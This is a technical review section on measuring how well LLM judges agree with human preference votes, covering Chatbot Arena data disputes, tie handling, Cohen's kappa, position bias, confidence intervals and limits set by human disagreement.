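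Voters' standards rose as well. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month from May 2023 to August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes both early and late in the period, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. It also rose among returning voters, identified by network address. Harder prompts and changes to the site did not explain the trend, but the data don't establish whether exposure to better AI caused it.

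In 2024, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend, while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. So an old reference may still work for testing which response a judge prefers, but not for testing whether it rates a response as good enough. Chen and colleagues suggest permanently keeping some unchanged models in the battles to measure how far standards have moved. When they estimated the drift from other models' battles and subtracted it, the average monthly rise for a given model fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

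An old ranking can also become inaccurate because people start asking for different things. Singh and colleagues simulated four systems with different strengths on two kinds of task, and gradually shifted the battles from one kind to the other. Retiring one system halfway through changed the final order of all four, because its score mostly reflected the old tasks. Frick and colleagues' remedy for both leakage and ageing is to collect preferences again, since Arena keeps producing votes.

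### The dispute over Arena's own data

That remedy depends on Arena being a sound source, which Singh and colleagues dispute. Most of them work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on Arena's leaderboard. They drew on data covering 2 million battles and 243 models, and they accuse Arena of letting a few companies test many private variants of a model and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, mostly by asking anonymous models which company had made them.

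Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result, because every score contains some luck and the highest is likely to be a lucky one. Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree about the size of this gain. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage of their paper and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena replied that these numbers depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ, and estimated the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of battles, and one with an 11-point lead wins about 52%.

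Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model in Arena. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the difference is ordinary noise because the margins of error overlap. That is correct, but a company that publishes only its best score benefits from this noise. Arena's stronger reply is that new votes after release gradually reduce the effect of a lucky score.

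Fresh votes do not remove the advantage of finding the variant that Arena's visitors actually prefer. Arena considers this a benefit of testing, while Singh and colleagues see a risk of overfitting to one leaderboard. Choosing a variant this way does little harm to a test of whether a judge predicts Arena votes, since the ranking still reflects what voters preferred, but it is a problem for anyone who treats the ranking as a measure of general quality.

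Mistaking one model version for another is more damaging. In April 2025 Arena said that the Llama 4 Maverick version on its site was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the public version. If a researcher had collected answers from the public model and compared the judge's ranking with Arena's, the two rankings would have covered different versions of Maverick. The mix-up would not have affected an accuracy test on the stored responses.

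Singh and colleagues found that some Google and OpenAI models appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest figure for the smaller company Reka was 3.3%. They estimate that proprietary models received 61.4% of all the data. Arena objected to a claim that open models received only 8.8%, and said the true share was 40.9%. The 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models. With open-weight models included, Singh and colleagues' own estimate is 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

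Arena acknowledges that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its scoring method reweights the votes so that unequal sampling does not bias the scores. Rarely shown systems still have less certain scores because reweighting doesn't add votes, and retired systems have no recent votes at all. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. Unequal sampling affects accuracy tests mainly by letting a few companies' systems dominate the battles, which researchers can correct by balancing the sample, as Frick and colleagues did.

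Arena has since adopted some of the critics' proposals. It publishes a list of retired models. It also marks a score as preliminary if the votes were cast before the model's release, and removes the mark once enough new votes arrive. But companies may still test several private variants and withdraw them, and Arena still shares conversation data with the companies whose unreleased models it tests. A researcher who uses the leaderboard as a reference should therefore leave out preliminary scores and long-retired models. If the judge comes from one of those companies, its developers may also have seen conversations from the battles in the test.

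## Measuring pairwise accuracy

To measure pairwise accuracy, researchers run the judge on battles that people have voted on and count how often its verdicts match the votes. The result depends on several choices, including how they count ties, which alone can change the accuracy of the same verdicts from 85% to 65%.

### Getting one verdict per battle

Han and Kim's prompt asks which response "better serves the user's request" and allows up to three sentences of justification before the verdict. They finalized the prompt, the program that reads the verdicts and the analysis code before collecting the verdicts they reported. In an earlier trial run, their limit on output length had cut some judges off mid-answer, so they raised it and repeated the trial.

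The wording of the prompt can change many verdicts. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) varied the instructions for Arena-Hard's judge. When the criteria put accuracy first, the share of prompts whose outcome (win, tie or loss) changed was 6.7 percentage points higher than between identical reruns. It was 28.2 points higher when the judge gave its verdict without reasoning and the prompt also lacked several other instructions. An accuracy figure therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt.

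The next step is to swap the responses and ask again, because judges have position bias, a tendency to favour whichever response comes first (or second). Zheng and colleagues made their test of this deliberately hard by having one model answer each question twice, so that the two answers were about equally good. Of the 2023 models they tested, GPT-4 gave the same result in both orders 65.0% of the time, GPT-3.5 46.2% and Claude-v1 23.8%. On Han and Kim's battles between different systems, five recent judges had an order consistency (the share of battles with the same result in both orders) of between 78.5% and 89.4%.

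Position bias is strongest when the two texts are close in quality. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, LLM judges chose the easier of two school texts that teachers had also compared. When the order of the texts was swapped, Gemma-3-12B kept its choice in 96% of the pairs that the teachers' ratings put furthest apart, but in only 57% of the closest pairs. The direction of the bias can also depend on the task. When GPT-5.4-mini's choice changed after a swap, it had picked the text shown first both times in 97% of cases on the school texts, but the text shown second both times in 97% of cases on student essays. Researchers therefore can't use a single measurement of position bias to correct all their results.

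Swapping the order of the responses can separate a preference for a response from a preference for a position. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) does this with verdicts on a five-point scale, from +2 (first response much better) to −2 (second much better). If v₁ is the verdict with response X first and v₂ the verdict with X second, then the preference for X is (v₁ − v₂)/2 and the bias towards the first position is (v₁ + v₂)/2. For example, if the judge finds X much better when it comes first (+2) and slightly better when it comes second (−1), the preference for X is 1.5 and the position bias is 0.5. Both formulas assume that the steps on the scale are equal.

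Most judges return only "first", "second" or "tie", so the researcher needs a rule for combining the verdicts from the two response orders. Han and Kim follow Zheng and colleagues in counting a win only when the judge picks the same response in both orders. Tan and colleagues also count a win when the judge picks a response in one order and calls a tie in the other. Contradictory verdicts and double ties count as wrong, since neither identifies the correct response.

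Zheng and colleagues also mention an option that uses fewer judge calls: showing each battle once, with the two answers in random order. Over many battles, position bias then roughly cancels out of the systems' win rates. It still affects the judge's accuracy, because the judge will get about half of the battles it decides by position wrong.

Han and Kim treat a battle as missing if the judge refuses or gives an unreadable answer in either order. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 76 of 10,000 prompts and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused 39, while the other three judges refused none. No judge lacked a verdict on more than 29 of the 4,000 battles, so missing battles could change a judge's accuracy by at most 0.7 points. More sensitive requests could lead to many more refusals. Dropping those battles would then raise the score of a judge that refuses mainly on difficult ones, so it is safer to report the number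 of refusals and recalculate accuracy with them counted as errors.

### One judge, three numbers

Suppose that a judge and human voters have decided the same 100 battles, with these invented results:

| | Judge: first | Judge: second | Judge: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter: first | 30 | 4 | 8 | 42 |
| Voter: second | 6 | 26 | 6 | 38 |
| Voter: tie | 6 | 5 | 9 | 20 |
| Total | 42 | 35 | 23 | 100 |

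Accuracy with ties treats "tie" as a third possible answer:

accuracy with ties = (battles with the same winner + battles both call a tie) / all battles

Here that is (30 + 26 + 9)/100 = 65%.

Accuracy without ties leaves out every battle that either the voter or the judge called a tie:

accuracy without ties = same winner / (same winner + opposite winners)

The judge and the voter chose the same winner 56 times and opposite winners 10 times, so this is 56/66 = 85%.

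Cohen's kappa adjusts for the matches that two raters would get by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The observed agreement pₒ is 0.65. The agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is the voter's share of each answer multiplied by the judge's share, summed over the answers: 0.42 × 0.42 + 0.38 × 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.23 = 0.355. Kappa is then (0.65 − 0.355)/(1 − 0.355) = 0.46, which means the observed agreement is 46% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

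These invented numbers are close to real ones. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' GPT-4 judge agreed with human experts 66% of the time with ties included and 85% with ties excluded. The "over 80% agreement" in the paper's abstract excludes ties. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional-support chatbots, agreement between two LLM judges, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also rose when ties were excluded, from 66% to 82%.

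Leaving out ties can make a weak judge look strong, because when a judge contradicts itself on a hard battle, the result counts as a tie and isn't marked wrong. On Zheng and colleagues' Arena battles, GPT-4, Claude and GPT-3.5 scored close together without ties (87%, 84% and 83%), but GPT-4 was well ahead when ties were included (64%, 53% and 54%). The scores without ties covered 1,944 battles for GPT-4 but only 1,475 for Claude. Kappa doesn't remove this problem. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compared eight judges on advertising in chatbot answers, notes that large differences in tie use change both raw and chance-corrected agreement.

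Kappa also depends on how the researcher labels the answers. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) points out that kappa can be low despite high raw agreement if one system wins most battles. Suppose the voters and the judge each prefer a strong system in 90% of its battles, and they agree on 85% of those battles. If the labels are the systems' names, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, and kappa is only 0.17. If the labels are "first response" and "second response" and the order is random, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.70. Han and Kim use the positions in which the voter saw the responses as labels.

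The final step is a confidence interval. For a proportion p out of n battles, the Wilson interval is a good choice because it also works for small samples and for values near 100%:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence

For the example, this gives an interval of 55–74% with ties and 74–92% without. With fewer battles, the interval can be too wide to be useful. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) reports an accuracy of 84.6% on 26 comparisons without ties, with an interval of 66.5–93.8%.

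The formula assumes that the battles are independent, which they aren't if the same response appears in many of them. Sood formed 111,400 pairs from only 480 responses, and warns that a simple interval would exaggerate the precision. MT-Bench has a milder version of this problem, since all its votes concern six models' answers to 80 questions. The usual remedy is a bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the data with replacement, recalculates the statistic for each, and measures how much it varies. Han and Kim drew 1,000 such samples and got a 95% interval of 0.193 to 0.240 around their judges' median kappa of 0.217. If battles share responses, the researcher should resample whole prompts rather than single battles.

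### Why kappa drops so far on MT-Bench

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, June 2026) is the largest comparison of these measures. It ran 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, and collected about 541,000 judgments. Each RewardBench prompt has one preferred and one rejected response. The paper defines "exact match" as accuracy on the battles in which the human label is not a tie. The table gives exact match and kappa for five of the judges.

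| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9%, κ 0.511 | 96.4%, κ 0.841 | 95.6%, κ 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8%, κ 0.489 | 95.6%, κ 0.875 | 94.3%, κ 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1%, κ 0.465 | 66.4%, κ 0.283 | 89.2%, κ 0.769 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2%, κ 0.451 | 66.7%, κ 0.309 | 88.3%, κ 0.745 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8%, κ 0.376 | 69.6%, κ 0.372 | 90.1%, κ 0.798 |

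On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than its exact match, and 39 points lower on average. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, which they estimate at about one third because there are three possible labels. But correcting for chance agreement of one third would only lower an exact match of 85% to a kappa of 0.78, and they report about 0.48.

Most of the 39-point drop seems to come from ties. Exact match leaves out the battles that voters called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them as a third label. Without ties there are two possible answers, and guessing is right half the time, so correcting for chance would turn the judges' average exact match of 83% into a kappa of about 0.66. That accounts for 17 points, and including the ties accounts for the other 22. The invented table shows the same pattern, with agreement falling from 85% to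 65% when ties count, and then to 0.46 after the correction for chance.

RewardBench supports this explanation because it has no ties. Its average exact match is 91%, so chance correction should lower it by about 9 points, and the observed drop was 10. Norman and colleagues sensibly advise reporting kappa next to accuracy, but both numbers should cover the same battles. Otherwise a reader can't tell how much of the gap between them is due to chance.

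Norman and colleagues also had to randomise the order of the responses in RewardBench for kappa to be informative. The benchmark's standard loading program always puts the preferred response first, so a judge that always answers "first" would score 100%. Kappa would be zero for every judge, because when the human label is always the same, the observed agreement equals the agreement expected by chance.

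MT-Bench hardly separates these judges any more. All 21 have a kappa between 0.376 and 0.511 there, compared with 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench, which tests correctness rather than preference. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Kappa on JudgeBench rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4. All three scored about 0.45 on MT-Bench, where disagreement among the voters limits how high any judge can score.

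The study gives no confidence intervals, and on JudgeBench's 350 pairs the margin of error for an accuracy of 80% is about 4 points. The researchers also switched off or restricted reasoning in most models that normally reason before answering, so these models might do better in ordinary use.

### Consistent judges can still be wrong

A judge may also change its verdict on an unchanged prompt. Run-to-run consistency is the share of battles on which repeated runs give the same verdict. Han and Kim ran 500 battles three times and found identical results in 81% for GPT-6 Luna and 100% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran two judges ten times on 80 Arena-Hard prompts with fixed settings. All ten verdicts agreed on 76% to 93% of the prompts, depending on the judge and the order of the responses. On the remaining prompts, the verdict flipped in roughly a third of the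 runs.

A judge's total score can stay stable even when many of its individual verdicts change between runs. When Yorke reran Arena-Hard's default judge, the total score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts. Such changes matter a great deal to a developer who uses single verdicts as training data, though they may not matter to someone who only wants the total. They also mean that an accuracy figure from one run depends partly on chance.

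Repeating a run doesn't reveal errors that the judge makes every time. For example, a program that always picks the first response is perfectly consistent from run to run. Among Norman and colleagues' judges, Qwen 3 8B had both the highest test–retest reliability (0.992 out of 1) and the strongest position bias (0.192, where 0 means no bias and 0.5 means always choosing the same position). Its kappa on JudgeBench was only 0.289.

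Swapping the order of the two responses exposes position bias, but not other consistent mistakes. A judge that always picks the longer response gives the same verdict in either order and on every run, even when voters disagree. In Han and Kim's study, Claude Opus 5.5 was the most order-consistent judge, at 89.4%, but its kappa with the human votes was only 0.20. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less consistent, at 83.0%, but agreed with voters more, with a kappa of 0.27.

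Consistency is therefore a poor target when improving a prompt. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's order consistency from 65.0% to 77.5% by adding three examples of good judgments to the prompt. They kept the version without examples, partly because the longer prompt cost four times as much and partly because "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

### Forced choices, ties and coarse scores

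Many references contain only battles with a clear human winner, so the researcher has to decide how to score a tie from the judge. In the invented table, the voters picked a winner in 80 battles. The judge agreed with them in 56, disagreed in 10 and called a tie in 14. If ties count as errors, the judge's accuracy is 56/80 = 70%. If each tie counts as half correct, it is 63/80 = 79%. If the researcher drops the ties, it is 56/66 = 85%.

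If the prompt forbade ties and the judge guessed on those 14 battles, its accuracy would also be about 79%, though it may do better than guess. But if the reference includes human ties, a forced choice can never match them. On all 100 battles, this judge would lose its nine matching ties and gain about seven correct guesses, so its accuracy would fall from 65% to 63%.

Coarse scores also cause judge ties, and even a scale with many steps may not prevent them. In Sood's data, GPT-4.1-nano gave exactly 0.85 out of 1 to 61% of the responses. When Sood compared two systems' answers to the same prompt, the scores tied in 47% of cases. They tied in 86% of cases when the systems were near-copies, but in only 10% when one system was deliberately unhelpful. So some of these ties reflect a small difference in quality, at least as measured by GPT-5's reference labels.

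In other ties, the judge would pick one response if it compared the two directly. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found that scoring responses separately produced ties in 67% of pairs. The researchers then asked GPT-5 to directly compare the responses in 3,662 pairs that it had scored equally but where the reference ranked one response higher. It picked one response in 97.9% of these pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5%.

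Reward models have the opposite problem. They return scores with many decimals, so they almost never produce a tie, even when people see no difference. Machine-translation researchers dealt with this earlier. They test automatic metrics by checking whether a metric and a person put two translations of the same text in the same order, often using the statistic Kendall's tau. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) examined data in which people scored the two translations equally in up to 53% of pairs. The existing versions of tau treated ties differently from one another, and some could be gamed.

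Deutsch and colleagues instead proposed accuracy with ties, the measure that gave 65% in the invented table. They added tie calibration so that metrics with fine-grained scores could be compared fairly. Tie calibration treats any two scores that differ by no more than a threshold ε as a tie, and uses the ε that gives the highest accuracy.

For example, suppose a reward model's scores for five pairs of responses differ by 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 2 and 3. People call the first two pairs ties. They disagree with the model's choice on the third and agree on the last two. Without a threshold, the model gets two of the five right. With ε = 0.3 it gets four right, because the first two pairs become ties. With ε = 2 it gets only three right, because the fourth pair also becomes a tie.

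If a researcher picks ε on the test battles, the measured accuracy will be too high, so the threshold should come from other votes. Deutsch and colleagues found that a threshold chosen on one dataset may not carry over to another, and *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) cites later work that found tie calibration unreliable. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) examines an alternative that correlates differences in a metric's scores with differences in human scores. This can't be done with Arena's votes because they record a winner but not the margin.

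### Using the judge's probabilities

A written verdict doesn't show how close the decision was. Before a language model writes "A" or "B", it assigns a probability to each option, and the usual method keeps only the most likely one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares this with averaging all the options, weighted by probability. In the paper's illustration, a judge rates two short stories from 1 to 5. The most likely score is 5 for both, which would be a tie, but the average scores are 3.84 and 3.31, so the first story wins.

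When ties counted as half a point, the average score was more accurate than the likeliest score in 92 of 120 tests on RewardBench and MT-Bench. Much of the gain came from breaking ties. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench responses from 1 to 9 without reasoning first, the likeliest scores tied in 17% of pairs, and the averages were right in 72% of those. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, 35% of pairs tied, and the averages were right in 69% of them. On MT-Bench, using the average raised Llama's accuracy from 71.9% to 81.5% and GPT-4o's from 80.5% to 83.2%. These figures cover only items on which all the human voters agreed, so they aren't comparable with accuracy on ordinary votes.

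Probabilities also help when the judge's verdict changes with the order of the responses. Suppose a judge gives response X a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The written verdicts count as a tie, but X's average probability is 65%, so X wins. Averaging the probabilities before choosing a winner raised Llama's accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%. For GPT-4o, a similar change added less than one point.

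Reasoning before the verdict can reduce the benefit of using a judge's probabilities, because by the end of its explanation a model usually gives nearly all the probability to one option. When Wang and colleagues had judges score responses and used the probability-weighted average, leaving out the reasoning improved accuracy in 30 of 40 tests. But when the small judge Prometheus-2-7B chose directly between two responses, its accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4% without reasoning. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also found that most judges were less consistent without explaining their verdicts first. Leaving out the reasoning is therefore mainly worth trying when the judge assigns scores and its probabilities are available. Wang and colleagues tested only models from 2023 and 2024, so their result is worth checking again with a newer judge.

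However, probabilities are often unavailable. Norman and colleagues could not test how well their judges' confidence matched their accuracy, because most providers don't release the necessary data. Probabilities can also be badly overconfident. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had judges decide which of two search results was more relevant. In about 75% of the pairs that ended as ties, the judge was more than 95% confident in both orders, even though its two verdicts contradicted each other.

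## How human disagreement limits accuracy

No judge can match every human vote, because people disagree. If seven of ten voters prefer one response and three prefer the other, a judge that gives one verdict will contradict at least three of them.

Let h be the chance that a random voter picks the majority preference, the response that most people would choose. Let q be the chance that the judge picks it. Leaving ties aside, the judge and the voter agree if both pick the majority preference or if both miss it. If their errors are independent, the expected agreement is

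agreement = qh + (1 − q)(1 − h)

A perfect judge always picks the majority preference (q = 1), so its expected agreement with individual voters is h, the rate at which they pick that preference themselves. If voters do so 70% of the time, no judge's expected agreement can exceed 70%. AlpacaEval's annotators were slightly more divided, with a single annotator matching the majority 65.7% of the time.

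The formula also gives the same score to very different judges:

| | h | q | Judge and voter agree | Two voters agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good judge, divided voters | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 + 0.03 = 66% | 58% |
| Poor judge, united voters | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 + 0.03 = 66% | 82% |

Swapping q and h doesn't change the result, so accuracy against single votes can't distinguish these two cases. Nearly every Arena battle has only one vote. Claude 3.5's 67% accuracy on PPE and the low kappas in Han and Kim's study could therefore come from poor judges, divided voters, or both.

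A second vote on the same battles helps resolve this. Two voters agree when both pick the majority preference or both vote against it, which happens at a rate of h² + (1 − h)². If the measured agreement rate is a, then h = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2, and the first formula gives q.

In the top row of the table, the judge agrees with voters more often than voters agree with each other. The difference between the two rates is (q − h)(2h − 1), which is positive whenever q is greater than h and h is above one half. So a judge can exceed human–human agreement by picking the majority preference more reliably than a single voter does.

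Some battles divide voters more than others, so a judge's agreement with votes depends on which battles it gets wrong as well as how many. Suppose h is 0.95 in half of the battles and 0.55 in the other half. A judge with q = 0.75 in both halves would agree with 62.5% of votes. A judge with q = 0.95 on the clear battles and 0.55 on the divided ones has the same average q but would agree with 70.5% of votes, because most of its errors are in battles where voters are split anyway.

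### The MT-Bench result

Zheng and colleagues made the best-known comparison of this kind in 2023. Six models, from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, answered MT-Bench's two-part questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. The voters' instructions were similar to the prompt GPT-4 received as a judge, and they could see a reference solution for some questions, such as those on mathematics.

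| | GPT-4 and an expert | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| First question, without ties | 85% | 81% |
| Follow-up, without ties | 85% | 82% |
| First question, with ties | 66% | 63% |
| Follow-up, with ties | 66% | 67% |

If all the battles were equally divisive, the 81% would mean h is about 0.89, and GPT-4's 85% would mean q is about 0.95. Even a perfect judge would then have scored only about 89%, four points above GPT-4.

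Zheng and colleagues point out that the comparison favours GPT-4. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of voters agrees, but a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three voters. The researchers therefore also compared experts with the majority of expert votes. With ties excluded, experts matched the majority 90–91% of the time. This ceiling is less informative than it looks because each expert's own vote counted towards the majority. If two experts agree on 81% of battles and each gets half a point when they split, their match with the "majority" is automatically 90.5%.

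GPT-4 matched the majority 85% of the time, well below the 95% that the formula implies. But each comparison had only about 1.6 votes, so the "majority" was often one person, and the true value of q remains uncertain.

GPT-4's four-point lead over the experts is also uncertain. It is based on 859 judge–expert comparisons and 479 expert–expert comparisons, so the margin of error is about four points even if all the comparisons were independent. With ties included, the lead disappears on the follow-up questions. The data support the paper's claim that GPT-4 agreed with experts about as often as they agreed with each other, but not that it agreed with them more often.

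The choice of systems also affected these numbers. GPT-4's agreement with experts rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for pairs with very different win rates. MT-Bench included easy pairs such as GPT-4 against LLaMA-13B. Using six equally strong models instead would probably have lowered both kinds of agreement.

Some of the disagreement may have come from experts' mistakes. When an expert's vote differed from GPT-4's verdict, the researchers showed GPT-4's explanation to the expert. Experts called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. These results could mean that the experts had overlooked something, or that GPT-4 can generate a persuasive explanation for either answer.

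### Using people as the yardstick

Because the ceiling varies between datasets, several researchers compare the judge with a person on the same items. The comparison is fair only if both are measured against the same target. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows what goes wrong when the targets differ. Six people rated 400 commit messages (programmers' notes on code changes) on how well each explained the reason for the change. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle several raters and ordered scores.

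GPT-4's agreement with the median of six human ratings was 0.75, slightly below the 0.78 that He and colleagues found when they compared each person with the median of the other five. The raters' agreement with one another was only 0.69, but that figure is not a fair baseline for GPT-4 because one person's rating is a less steady target than a median.

Looking only at disputed items is also misleading, because anyone whose scores play no part in selecting those items will tend to look good on them. On code summaries where three raters each gave a different content score, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median was 0.41 to 0.45, while the raters' agreement with one another was about zero. He et al. then put a person in the judge's role and selected the summaries on which the other two raters disagreed. The person "beat" those raters by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python.

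In this study, the newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 all scored significantly below the held-out person in each of the nine comparisons that covered a full set of items. The comparisons used ratings rather than pairwise verdicts, though, so a judge could lose agreement just by being stricter than the raters. The researchers also reused prompts from studies of older models.

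The alternative annotator test, or alt-test, turns the comparison with a held-out person into a yes-or-no decision. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe the procedure:

1. At least three people label a shared set of items, and 50 to 100 items are often enough.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each item, the researcher calculates what share of the remaining people gave the same answer as the judge, and what share gave the same answer as the excluded person.
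3. The judge gets a point if its share is at least as high as the person's. The person gets a point if theirs is at least as high as the judge's. If the shares are equal, both get a point.
4. The average number of points per item is each side's advantage probability. A paired t-test checks whether the judge's is significantly higher than the person's minus an allowance, ε.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person and corrects for the number of tests.
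6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

For example, suppose three people vote A, A and B, and the judge picks A. If the researcher excludes the person who chose B, only the judge gets a point, because the two remaining people both chose A. If the researcher excludes someone who chose A, that person and the judge both get a point, because they gave the same answer.

The allowance, ε, represents the savings from not hiring people, so a judge can pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. In their experiments, almost every judge passed on almost every dataset when ε was above 0.3. When ε was below 0.05, every judge failed on all but one dataset.

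On eight of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed the alt-test with the suggested values and no examples in the prompt. None passed on MT-Bench. There, GPT-4o matched the experts' majority on 68% of items, while the experts agreed with each other on 66%, but GPT-4o didn't win against any of the three experts. Zheng and colleagues interpreted similar percentages as human-level agreement, but the alt-test is stricter because it requires statistical evidence against each expert. The MT-Bench sample was also small, with 120 items and about two experts per item, so removing one expert often left just one for comparison.

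Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under this test always returns the majority vote. If one answer is very common, a judge can therefore score well by giving that answer most of the time. In SummEval, the set of rated summaries, people gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-v3 also gave mostly top scores, and its advantage probability on that criterion was 0.87, compared with about 0.45 for the other models. Yet its correlation with the human ratings across SummEval was only 0.12. The researchers suggest giving more weight to the rarer labels in such cases.

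### When a judge agrees with people more than they agree with each other

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) used the alt-test on a task on which people disagree sharply. In the study, 288 participants picked the more persuasive of two arguments for banning single-use plastics. Each participant judged 10 pairs from a pool of 50, which gives an average of about 58 votes per pair, far more than in MT-Bench.

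Two participants agreed 56.0% of the time, and alpha was 0.118, not far above chance. GPT-5-mini, the judge, matched the majority vote on 72.0% of pairs. The 16-point gap doesn't show how much better the judge was than a participant, because the first figure compares two individuals and the second compares the judge with a majority. Agreement of 56% implies that a typical participant would match the majority about 67% of the time, and GPT-5-mini would agree with a single participant about 58% of the time. The judge does slightly better than a typical participant by either measure, but with 50 pairs the 95% interval for its 72% runs from 58% to 83%, which includes the participant's 67%.

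The judge's advantage probability of 0.841 is less impressive than it looks beside the 72%, because the judge gets a point whenever it gives the same answer as the excluded person. By the estimate above, that happens in about 58% of cases, which account for most of the 0.841. The person also gets a point in these cases, so the alt-test compares the two advantage probabilities instead of using the judge's alone.

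People agree far more when they check answers against a reference answer. In Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues' *Judge's Verdict* (2025), three experts and 54 LLM judges used reference answers to score 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right. The average kappa between two experts was 0.80. Little of this agreement carries over to preferences between chatbot responses, which usually have no reference answer.

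Han and colleagues first removed judges whose scores correlated with the experts' average at less than 0.80, which left 36. Correlation alone is not enough because a judge could put the answers in the right order and still be consistently too harsh. For each remaining judge, they took its average kappa with the three experts, subtracted the experts' average kappa with each other, and divided by the standard deviation of the experts' kappas:

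z = (κ of the judge − mean κ of the experts) / standard deviation

Han and colleagues call a judge "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if z is above 1. Of the 36 judges, 23 were human-like and 4 were super-consistent. The researchers suggest that the super-consistent judges may be more reliable than people, or may be oversimplifying complex decisions.

A simpler possibility, based on the formula for agreement, is that these four judges match the consensus slightly more often than one expert does. Their kappas range from 0.804 to 0.813, barely above the experts' 0.801, and none of them would remain in the category if the cutoff for z rose from 1 to 1.5. The standard deviation used to calculate z is also unreliable because it comes from only three pairs of experts.

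A judge can also agree with an expert about as well as a second expert does, yet make serious errors on clear cases. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, an expert and the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled 320 responses, and a second expert labelled 100 of them. On a four-way label for the outcome of the model's claim, kappa was 0.52 between judge and expert and 0.54 between experts. When the two experts agreed, the judge gave their label in only 44.9% of cases. This rose to 85.2% when the researchers reduced the four labels to whether the model kept or dropped its claim. Checking a judge on items that people agree about is a simple way to find such errors.

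### Disagreement as information

So far, the majority preference has served as the right answer and every other vote as an error. That is reasonable if a voter misread a response, but not if voters simply wanted different things, such as a short answer or a detailed one.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call a rating task indeterminate if many items have more than one correct rating. They separate three sources of variation in human ratings: people may interpret the task differently, make careless errors, or find several options reasonable. The third causes variation because the usual format, forced choice, lets raters select only one option.

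Suppose 100 people split 60–40 on each of two battles. In the first battle, 60 people firmly prefer one response and 40 firmly prefer the other. In the second, all 100 find either choice reasonable, and 60 happen to click on the same one. Both battles have an h of 0.6, but any verdict on the first contradicts at least 40 people's firm preferences, while nobody would object to either verdict on the second.

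Guerdan and colleagues propose asking instead for a response set, meaning every option the rater considers reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, adding a "maybe" option provides the same information if raters always choose it when both answers seem reasonable. A tie button on a pairwise comparison provides some of this information, but some voters may use it to say that the responses are equally good and others to say that the choice depends on what the user wants.

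Forced choice can also make researchers select the wrong judge. Suppose people think some comments could reasonably be labeled either toxic or not toxic, but usually pick "not toxic" when allowed only one label. A judge that also gives both labels when allowed, but picks "toxic" when forced to choose, will look inaccurate on these comments, while a judge that always answers only "not toxic" will look excellent. If a developer wants to filter out every comment that people might consider toxic, the first judge is the better choice.

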